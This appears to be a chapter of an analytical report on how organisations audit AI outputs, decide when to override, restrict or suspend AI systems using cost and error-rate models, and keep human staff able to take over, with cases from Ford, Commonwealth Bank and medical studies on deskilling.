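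An audit of a random sample of outputs can find errors that produced no alarm, override or complaint. It requires a complete list of outputs to sample from, reviewers who can judge them and enough evidence to do so. The organisation learns the results when the reviewers finish, so if it audits once a month, it may learn of an error several weeks late.

If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains at least one error is

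1 − (1 − p)^n.

At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 149 gives a 95% chance, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. But reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise a share h of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − h × p)^n.

With h = 0.6, reviewers will recognise an error in 1.2% of outputs. They need to check 249 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they check 149, the chance is 83%.

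| Error rate | Outputs needed if reviewers recognise every error | Outputs needed if they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If perfect reviewers find nothing in 149 outputs, the error rate is probably below 2%. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%. False alarms also add work. Reviewers who wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs would flag about 24 correct outputs in a sample of 249, along with the three real errors they could expect to find.

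Detecting that a model has become worse takes a larger sample than finding one error. Suppose the usual error rate is 2%, reviewers recognise every error, and the organisation investigates when a monthly sample of 149 outputs contains six or more errors. It would investigate needlessly in about 8% of ordinary months. If the error rate doubled to 4%, it would notice in only about 55% of months. Combining several months of results would help, but would delay the warning.

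Random sampling is also inefficient when errors concentrate in one group. Suppose a model is wrong in 40% of cases from one clinic that supplies 5% of all cases, and right everywhere else. The overall error rate is 2%, so reviewers who sample from all cases need 149 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Reviewers who sample only that clinic need six, or eleven if they recognise only 60% of errors. But they first have to suspect the clinic, perhaps because of a cluster of overrides or missing data. An organisation can review a fixed number of outputs from each clinic, along with a general random sample to find problems it hasn't anticipated.

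Audits matter most when nobody routinely reviews the outputs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would report X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Nobody would override these reports, and hospitals would have no radiologist's reading to compare them with. The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. Reports of harm would not be enough, according to the article, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

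An audit also has to include cases that a system hid from its users. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose software for submarines that would hide low-value security alerts from a busy operator. They have not tested the design. It would store every alert that the AI handled alone and require operators to review samples at intervals. Without the stored alerts, nobody could find out how many real intrusions the software had hidden.

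## Deciding when to override, restrict or suspend a system

Audits, complaints and outcome data can show that a system makes errors. To decide what to do about them, an organisation also has to consider whatever would replace the system, which will cost money and make errors too. The organisation can override a single output, check more outputs, restrict the system to some cases, or suspend it, and it needs different evidence for each.

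### What each response requires

An operator can override a single output using evidence about that case alone. If a model issues an alert for a pump at a waterworks, but the pump's bearing is cool and its oil is clean, the operator can reject the alert without knowing how the model performs on other pumps.

Checking more makes sense when something seems wrong with the system but nobody knows how much or where. Finding clean bearings in three pumps in a row would justify measuring the bearing temperature before a mechanic opens the next pump. Extra checks also provide data for a later decision, as long as staff record whether each output was right.

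Restriction keeps the system in use for some cases and sends the rest to the fallback. It requires evidence that the errors concentrate in one group of cases, and a way to recognise that group before anyone acts on the output. The waterworks has evidence that the errors concentrate in pumps with the new bearings, and it can identify those pumps from its purchasing records. It could ignore their vibration alerts and inspect the pumps on a fixed schedule. Some organisations instead sort individual cases by the model's confidence.

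Suspending the whole system calls for evidence that it performs worse overall than the fallback, or that its errors could be severe and nobody can tell which cases they affect. The University of Michigan's hospital suspended its sepsis alerts with less evidence than this standard calls for.

### The AI against its fallback

Let e_A be the share of cases in which the AI's errors take effect, e_F the same share for the fallback, L the loss per error, n the number of cases a day and C the extra daily cost of the fallback. Suspension pays, on average, when

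(e_A − e_F) × L × n > C.

Imagine an insurer whose AI system processes 1,000 claims a day. Staff could process them instead for an extra $6,000 a day, and would make errors in 5% of claims. Each error costs $200. If the AI is wrong in 9% of claims, staff would make 40 fewer errors a day and save $8,000, so the insurer should suspend the AI. If the AI is wrong in 7% of claims, staff would make only 20 fewer errors and save $4,000, so suspension would lose $2,000 a day. Suspension breaks even when the AI is wrong in 8% of claims.

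In the second case, where the AI's error rate is 7%, switching to staff would cost more than keeping the AI. The AI's 70 daily errors cost $14,000. The staff would cost $6,000, and their own 50 errors would cost another $10,000. A manager who compares the AI with perfection will overlook the staff's errors and wrongly decide to switch.

The rate e_A counts only the errors that remain after operators check the output, and the insurer can estimate it from audits. If the AI is wrong in 9% of claims and operators correct 60% of those errors, 3.6% of claims go wrong, which is lower than the fallback's error rate. The rule also assumes that an error causes the same loss whether it comes from the AI or the fallback. If the losses differ, the left side becomes (e_A × L_A − e_F × L_F) × n, where L_A and L_F are the losses per error from the AI and the fallback.

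A milder response may be better than suspending the AI, even when suspending it is better than carrying on. Suppose the 9% error rate is an average, and the AI is wrong on 25% of the 200 claims on handwritten forms and 5% of the other 800. Staff cost $6 more per claim than the AI. The insurer could also run an extra check on every claim, which would catch a third of the AI's errors and cost $3 per claim, including time spent on false alarms.

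| Response | Errors a day | Loss from errors | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 90 | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Check every claim | 60 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Give handwritten forms to staff | 50 | $10,000 | $1,200 | $11,200 |
| Suspend | 50 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |

Restriction is cheapest here because staff are no better than the AI on the other 800 claims, so paying them $4,800 to process those claims would prevent no errors. This result assumes that staff get only 5% of handwritten forms wrong. People also struggle with bad handwriting, and if staff got 20% of these forms wrong, restriction would save only $800 a day and the extra check would be the better choice. The result also assumes that the fallback costs less when it handles fewer claims, but a standby team on fixed salaries costs as much for 200 claims as for 1,000.

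### Uncertain rates, severe errors and delay

If auditors find nine errors in 100 claims, the AI's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%, a range that includes the break-even point. They would need to check about 3,100 claims to narrow the margin to one percentage point either way.

The loss rises in proportion to the error rate, so the insurer can choose between the AI and staff using its best estimate, even if the range is wide. The range matters for deciding whether to collect more data first. Another day with the AI costs $2,000 more than a day with staff if the true rate is 9%, but $16,000 more if it is 16%. The best estimate should also allow for why someone checked the error rate, because a manager who investigates after an unusually bad week will overestimate the rate if she uses only that week's figures.

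Rare severe errors can matter more than all the ordinary ones. Suppose one AI decision in 100,000 wrongly refuses urgent treatment and costs $2 million. That happens about once every 100 days and costs $20,000 a day on average, more than the 90 ordinary errors do. An audit of 3,000 claims has only a 3% chance of including such a case. Staff may also refuse urgent treatment by mistake, but if they do so half as often, using them instead saves $10,000 a day on average. That is enough to justify suspending the AI even if staff make as many ordinary errors. The insurer could not distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000 with any realistic audit, so it would have to rely on near misses, tests with difficult cases and what it knows about the cause of the error.

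Averages are a poor guide to irreversible harm, because later savings do not bring back a patient who has died. The insurer can suspend the AI briefly and resume using it after investigating. Using staff for three days costs at most $18,000 more than using the AI, assuming that the AI is no better than staff. If there is a 1% chance that the AI would make a $2 million error in those three days that staff would not, the suspension saves an expected $20,000, which is more than the extra cost, so it is worthwhile.

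Switching may also take time. If the insurer needs two days to bring in staff, it should act on the error rate it expects in two days. When the rate is rising by one percentage point a day, it should call staff in at 6% so that they start work when the rate reaches 8%. If engineers will repair the fault tomorrow, it shouldn't call staff in at all. While it waits for staff or a repair, it can check more claims or hold back the ones most likely to be wrong.

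### Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming

An organisation that stops and resumes using an AI system at the same error rate may switch back and forth by chance alone. Suppose the insurer audits 200 claims a day and the AI's true error rate stays at 8%. The measured error rate will vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. The table compares a single threshold of 8% with a pair of thresholds, where the insurer stops above 10% and resumes below 6%.

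| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in audit | 7% | 9% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 7% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| One threshold | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| Two thresholds | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off | on |

With one threshold the insurer switches eight times in ten days, and with two it switches twice. Each switch means rearranging shifts and handing over half-finished claims, and people make mistakes during handovers.

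The cost of switching determines the minimum gap between the error rates at which the insurer stops and resumes using the system. In this example, each percentage point above the break-even rate of 8% costs $2,000 a day. If a switch costs $5,000 and the insurer expects the new situation to last five days, the error rate must be at least half a point from break-even for the switch to pay for itself. The insurer should therefore stop above 8.5% and resume below 7.5%. If audits are noisy, it should widen the gap or average several days of results. But if the gap is so wide that the insurer stops only at 10%, a system that stays just below that rate keeps running and costs almost $4,000 a day more than staff would.

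The insurer also needs data to decide whether to resume using the AI. During the suspension, none of the AI's decisions take effect, so the insurer has to run it in silent mode and compare its outputs with what staff decide or what later proves right. A low error rate over a few days could be luck, but it is better evidence if engineers have also found and removed the cause of the earlier errors.

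### Models of optimal takeover

Engineers and mathematicians have modelled this choice formally, mostly for machines that a human can take over while they run. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models control passing between a human and an autonomous system at discrete steps. It compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in charge with the cost under human control. In a version simplified to single numbers, the machine keeps control while the human's advantage is smaller than H/p, where H reflects the cost of switching and p is the human's propensity to step in. If H is 10, the threshold is 20 for a human with p = 0.5 and 12.5 for an attentive one with p = 0.8. Control returns to the machine only when both sides agree, so the conditions for stopping and resuming differ here too.

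*Flip-Team* (2026) describes a similar system in which a person's attempt to take over from the machine can fail, so people can't assume their first attempt will work. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success and attempts are independent, the machine is still in control after three attempts about 3% of the time.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, add the idea that errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit then mislead it further. In their simulation, the rate of incidents at time t is

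λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × (the combined effect of past incidents).

Here μ is a constant background rate and e is checking effort, from 0 to 1. Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, and the effect fades with time. Incidents are either false beliefs about the project or invalid actions, and each kind can lead to the other.

In one model, control alternates between a human who works with AI help and an AI that works alone with almost no checking. The human is more reliable but costs more. A policy sets the amount of productive work, the level of checking and the urgency of switching. Urgency is expressed as a switching rate ν instead of an exact time, so the average wait for a switch is 1/ν. The score is project quality minus operating costs, switching fees and a penalty for unstable results.

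Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with a memory of when incidents had occurred. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards through trial and error. They tested the policy on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting point. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | AI in control at start | Human in control at start |
|---|---|---|
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
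| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |
| Learned switching with memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching with memory beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the approximate optimum. When the human started in control, switching without memory did worse than never switching. The same memory did not help two other learning methods that Yan and colleagues tried. Their margins of error leave out differences between training runs, so some of the gaps in the table may come from a lucky or unlucky run.

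The policy responded sensibly to changes in risk and cost. Projects that started under the AI spent 0.9% of their time under human control when past incidents had half their normal effect on later ones, 46% when the effect was normal, and 74% when it was one and a half times normal. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of normal cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. When Yan and colleagues quadrupled the switching fee, projects that started under human control switched 0.7 times on average instead of 1.9, and the human's share rose from 58% to 82%. A high fee makes whoever has control keep it for longer, as does a wide gap between the thresholds for stopping and resuming.

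These results depend on the strong assumption that the supervisor learns of every incident as soon as it happens. Real operators miss many errors and discover others weeks later. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection would let incidents accumulate and might make sustained supervision more valuable. Their model also excludes emergency stops. It assumes that checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another but does not change the background rate of incidents. That rate alone produces an average of 4.8 incidents per project, so a policy that kept the human in charge almost throughout still had 4.9.

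Yan and colleagues used records of real agents only to test whether past incidents help to predict later ones. They fitted their model to logs of coding agents from five software projects, then tested it on 78 later sessions with 52 incidents. The model predicted the timing of those incidents better with incident history than without it. The log-likelihood rose by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which means the likelihood was about 1.2 times as high per incident. History also improved predictions in a second dataset, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions by agents on benchmark tasks.

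The evidence from the coding sessions is limited. Of the 78 sessions, 49 had no incident and 21 had one, so only eight could show one error following another. The labels are provisional, and the researchers explored the data before choosing this test. In an earlier split with 26 test sessions, the gain in timing was 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5.

Even a solid result of this kind would not show that one error causes the next, because hard tasks also produce several errors in a row, as Yan and colleagues point out. If a false belief is spreading through an agent's work, a human who corrects it early prevents later errors, but a human who takes over a task that is simply hard may make errors too. The records contain no test of human takeover, and the simulation's costs and effects were not estimated from them. The records support looking more closely at an agent after a recent error,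 but an organisation can't use them to decide when to take control or give it back.

### Abandoning a system that is better than its substitute

People can also suspend a system too readily. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 4% of claims wrong, which is 40 errors a day. A manager who sees those errors, and has no record of the 50 that staff would make, may bring the staff back. The insurer then pays $6,000 a day for staff and loses another $2,000 a day from the ten extra errors.

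In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people make this mistake. In five studies with 2,367 participants, people and a statistical model forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the main task, participants saw how the model had performed, how a human had performed, both or neither. They then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

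In every study, people forecast less accurately than the model, with 15–29% more error in forecasts about students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than those who hadn't seen it perform. The difference for this subgroup was statistically clear in three of the four studies that tested it.

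Participants seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen neither forecaster perform, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing human mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in humans. In terms of the suspension rule, people raised their estimate of e_A but not of e_F.

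They also expected too much accuracy. In the largest study, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank 17 right themselves. The model ranked six right, and people ranked about two. But disappointment that the model was imperfect can't fully explain why people were less likely to choose it after seeing it perform. Among participants who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The drop is real, but most participants in both groups still chose the model.

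Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in human forecasts. This helps to reconcile their experiments with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Logg and colleagues acknowledge the earlier evidence that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err, and cite work in which people relied on friends over software for recommendations of books, films and jokes.

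Larger reviews likewise suggest that people's reaction to AI depends on the task. According to MIT Sloan (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from experiments with consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, a fifth of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Neither review shows how often organisations give up a good system, because consumers choosing a service are in a different position from operators who have watched a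 system fail at work.

Users of generative AI may react differently again. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants lowered their bids in response to repeated failures, but by less than they should have.

People seem to tolerate errors better when they have some control over the output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports from three further forecasting studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes the benefit to a sense of control, because users feel able to correct the model's errors. Whether accuracy improves depends on the quality of their changes. Allowing only small adjustments limits the damage from bad changes, but it also prevents an operator from fully rejecting an output she knows is wrong.

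Rejecting a correct output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. In the paper's own experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may be the reason, but fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from differences in who attends West Point.

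An organisation can guard against giving up a good system by counting the fallback's errors as carefully as the AI's. If it audits only the AI, every error it finds will look like a reason to suspend the system. The insurer could give the same random sample of claims to the AI and to staff, then have reviewers judge both sets of decisions without knowing which is which.

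## Falling back on human judgement

When an insurer suspends its AI system, it needs enough staff who can decide claims well without it. An organisation can lack only the skill or only the numbers. Ford, the American carmaker, concluded that it had made too little use of its most experienced engineers, while Commonwealth Bank in Australia tried to cut staff it still needed to answer the phones.

### What experienced staff know

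Experienced staff often know things that a model never receives, such as the change of bearings at the waterworks. Sánchez suggests that doctors can also draw out a patient's circumstances and wishes, which may never reach a model that works from digitised data. No direct comparison supports this suggestion.

People who understand what causes a pattern can predict when it will stop holding. A doctor who knows that viruses also cause fever can expect fever to become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis as soon as a viral epidemic begins. But engineers can retrain a model only once they have data on new patients' outcomes.

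People can also help because they remember unusual cases. An engineer who remembers a single failure from fifteen years ago knows where to look when the same noise returns, whereas that one failure would have almost no effect on a statistical model. Doctors store much of their knowledge as illness scripts, which are mental outlines linking who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and which symptoms follow. Sánchez cites an evaluation in which clinical experts read scripts that GPT-4 had written for 184 diseases. They judged 56.0% sufficient for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. The experts evidently noticed gaps, but without the same ratings for scripts written by doctors, it's unclear whether doctors would have left fewer.

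### Errors and differences among people

Human judgement is also often wrong. Singh and colleagues, whom Sánchez cites, estimated the rate of diagnostic error in American outpatient care at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year. The Swedish mammography trial compared an AI-supported service with its human fallback. Standard reading by two radiologists had a sensitivity of 73.8%, so it missed about a quarter of the cancers, which were diagnosed before the next screening. Reading with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%. A screening programme that went back to two radiologists would still offer a good service, though slightly worse than with AI support.

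Telling people to think harder does not reliably help. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to misdiagnosis about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

Average error rates also hide differences between people. Suppose the insurer's ten staff get 5% of claims wrong on average, but eight of them get 3% wrong and the other two get 13% wrong. If the insurer suspends an AI with a 9% error rate on a day when only those two are free, the error rate on the claims they take over will rise from 9% to 13%.

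Staff may even have learned to make the AI's mistakes themselves. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, some participants kept making the AI's error after the researchers had switched the AI off. Mechanics who learned their trade from the waterworks model's alerts might likewise keep opening every pump that vibrates.

### Ford's veteran engineers

On 24 June 2026, Ford executives told reporters how the company had tried to fix its long-standing quality problems. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements. Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that Ford had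 hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers.

According to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, Poon said Ford's AI tools lacked knowledge because many veterans had left before the company could use what they knew to improve the tools. The written requirements specify what a part should do, but probably include much less about how similar parts have failed.

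Ford's figure of 350 includes people who had never left the company and people who had never worked there, so it is not a count of returning employees. Ford's press release (2026) counts roughly 300 veteran engineers hired into vehicle engineering. A later company statement, reported in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, gives more than 350 specialists added "through internal promotions or new talent". Carscoops, a car news site, also describes recruits from other carmakers and promotions from within. None of these accounts gives the number of people in each group.

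These engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to check parts for possible failures before the drawings reach a factory. They also train younger colleagues and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. Carscoops reports that before Ford launched a manual tailgate closure option on the Explorer, specialist Samuel Matt and his team found during testing that part of it did not work.

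Ford kept using its AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system that uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts an operator when it finds a fault. Ford runs it in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. The engineers supplement the AI with checks and knowledge, so the case is only partly an example of people taking over from a failed system.

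Some press reports gave a simpler account. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) claimed that the engineers were refining systems originally meant to replace them, and FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* referred to "AI-related layoffs". The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a public database of AI incidents, states that Ford caused 94 recalls by replacing experienced engineers with AI.

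Poon's quoted remarks do not go that far. He said Ford had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers, and The Next Web itself calls him vague about why they left. Carscoops traces the lost expertise to a 2019 restructuring, when Ford cut 7,000 jobs to become less bureaucratic. Rosenholtz concludes that Ford brought people back temporarily to train their own replacements, but the company says they work alongside newer staff and teach them to prevent problems. Ford's statements support a narrower account, in which it relied on automated tools that lacked its veterans' knowledge and later put veterans in charge of design reviews.

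It is also unclear how much the engineers improved Ford's cars. The day after the call, JD Power (2026), a market research firm, ranked Ford first among mainstream brands for initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. The ranking counts problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford's owners reported 152 per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before, while the industry average fell by 17 to 175.

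The engineers are only one possible explanation for those 24 problems. Ford had also put its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one leader in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in these areas, involved suppliers earlier and expanded its software testing. Its largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford (2026) attributes on its website to better software. Reviews of hardware designs are unlikely to explain that improvement. To isolate the engineers' contribution, Ford would have needed comparable vehicles developed with all the other changes but without the new reviews.

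Recalls don't yet show an improvement in safety. Jalopnik's *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (2026) counts 153 Ford recalls in 2025, covering 13.0 million vehicles, and 75 so far in 2026, covering 14.0 million. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because a recall can concern cars built years ago. But this also means nobody can yet say how well the newest cars will last.

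### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank also reversed a decision linked to AI, but for a different reason. In July 2025, the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot for customer calls. It said the bot was reducing the number of calls that reached staff. The Market Online, an Australian news site, puts the expected reduction at 2,000 calls a week.

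Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and the union's *WIN* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts in August. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the bank admitted workloads had grown.

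The bank told Information Age, a technology magazine, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

The bank misjudged how many calls would still need a person. None of these accounts mentions wrong answers from the bot. Wrong answers could have contributed, because a caller who gets no help may ring again, but neither side is reported to have argued this. A few months of call counts would have revealed the problem, which a test of the bot's accuracy would have missed.

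The bank kept using AI, and by May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without staff. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cites a report that hundreds of outsourced chat jobs had gone. If a chatbot that handles nine in ten conversations fails, and the company has only enough staff for the remaining one, those staff face ten times their usual number of conversations.

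### When there are too few people

Suppose ten people each review 200 AI-processed cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If processing a case by hand takes 12 minutes, each person can complete only 40 a day without the AI. The team would then finish 400 of its 2,000 daily cases, and it would need 50 people to finish them all.

The backlog lasts much longer than the suspension. After five days without the AI, 8,000 cases are waiting. When the AI returns, the ten staff spend the whole day on that day's 2,000 new cases, so the backlog does not shrink unless they work more. With 10% overtime, they clear an extra 200 cases a day and catch up in 40 working days.

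Restricting the AI to some cases also takes a lot of staff time. If the team does 200 cases a day by hand, that work takes up half of its day. In the other half, it can review only 1,000 of the remaining 1,800 outputs. The other 800 have to wait or go out unchecked.

In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. A programme that cut its staff to match would have only about 56% of the capacity it needs to go back to two readers for each examination. It could still give every woman a screening result by having one radiologist read each examination, which takes about half the standard workload, but there would be no second reader to catch what the first missed.

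An organisation that can't handle every case by hand has to choose which come first. Triage is sorting cases so that limited staff time prevents as much harm as possible. In the example, the 2,000 daily cases might fall into three groups.

| Kind of case | Cases a day | Minutes by hand | Cost of a day's delay | Cost avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 24 | $240 | $10.00 |
| Due this week | 300 | 8 | $40 | $5.00 |
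| Routine | 1,600 | 12 | $2 | $0.17 |

If staff take cases in order of arrival, they finish about a fifth of each kind, and the remaining cases cost $31,360 for each day they wait. If staff start with the cases where each minute of work saves the most money, they finish all 400 urgent and weekly cases in the same time. The remaining 1,600 routine cases cost only $3,200 for each day they wait.

Sorting takes half a minute per case, which uses 1,000 of the team's 4,800 minutes, so 125 of the cases due this week also have to wait. The cost of delay rises to $8,200, which is still far less than without triage. But if the suspended AI also labelled cases as urgent, staff can't rely on those labels. They also need to sort the backlog again as it ages, because a routine claim that can wait a day may become urgent after six weeks.

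An organisation that offers a reduced service does less for some or all cases, for example by extending deadlines, limiting opening hours or accepting only urgent requests. This works best when it keeps everything that doesn't depend on the faulty model. Sánchez describes a trial in four American stroke centres where software detected blocked arteries on scans and staff used a group messaging system. The software and messaging together shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. If a hospital had to switch off the detection software, it could keep the messaging and might lose only part of that gain.

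### Deskilling

The figure of 40 cases a day is based on the assumption that staff still work by hand as quickly and accurately as they once did. Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after doing it with AI for a time, would increase both the backlog and the error rate.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators are likely to have to take over when conditions are unusual and the task is hard, but they have had little recent practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her time had learned their skills by running plants by hand, which their successors might never do. She concluded that the most successful automated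 systems, which people rarely have to take over, may need the greatest investment in training.

An operator who takes over also has to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a summary from HFES, a professional society for human factors, warns that people who are out of the loop are less aware of the situation and take over less well. A person can lose this awareness within an hour without losing any skill. More practice won't restore it, but a good handover or a clear record of recent events can.

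Skills may also fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If office work is similar, an insurance clerk may remember how to fill in a form but have trouble noticing a suspicious claim.

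Deskilling also affects the decision to suspend a system. If the error rate of the insurer's staff rises from 5% to 6% after a year of working with the AI, the break-even point for suspension rises from 8% to 9%. A manager who relies on last year's staff error rate will suspend the AI too early.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence of deskilling from AI comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies performed without the AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

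| Colonoscopies without AI | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after the AI was introduced, and 31% lower when the researchers adjusted for other factors, so those factors don't explain the fall.

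Other differences between the two periods might explain the fall in detection. As Sánchez notes, the researchers did not randomise anyone, so the patients, the season or other trends could have changed. The doctors may also have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. It is also impossible to tell from the data which doctors got worse, because each performed only about 42 unaided procedures before AI was introduced and 34 after. With 42 procedures, chance alone moves a doctor's detection rate by about seven percentage points.

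Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to having software highlight polyps might search less carefully when it is off, although she could still find them if she tried. A reminder could fix that immediately, whereas lost skill takes practice to recover. Following the same doctors for several months after the AI was permanently switched off would help distinguish these explanations, since reduced attention should recover sooner than lost skill.

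Sánchez updated the review's search in August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The Polish result is therefore an early warning that nobody in that literature has yet confirmed or refuted.

The Polish loss would not by itself be a reason to stop using AI in colonoscopy. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A clinic with the same gains and loss would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. Detection would fall for patients whose doctor worked without AI, including everyone examined while the clinic suspended its use.

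### Keeping people able to take over

Regular unaided work is the most obvious way to prevent deskilling, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. In the office with ten staff, if each person does two cases a day by hand, those cases take 24 minutes and leave time for 190 reviews. The team then completes 1,920 cases a day instead of 2,000 and needs only about 4% more staff to make up the difference. If a manager picks the two cases at random, the results also show how accurate and fast the fallback currently is. Regular practice doesn't solve the capacity problem, because well-practised staff can still complete only 40 cases each a day by hand.

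There is little evidence that such practice works for people who use AI, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, yet their detection rate was lower than before. The rate might have fallen further without this practice.

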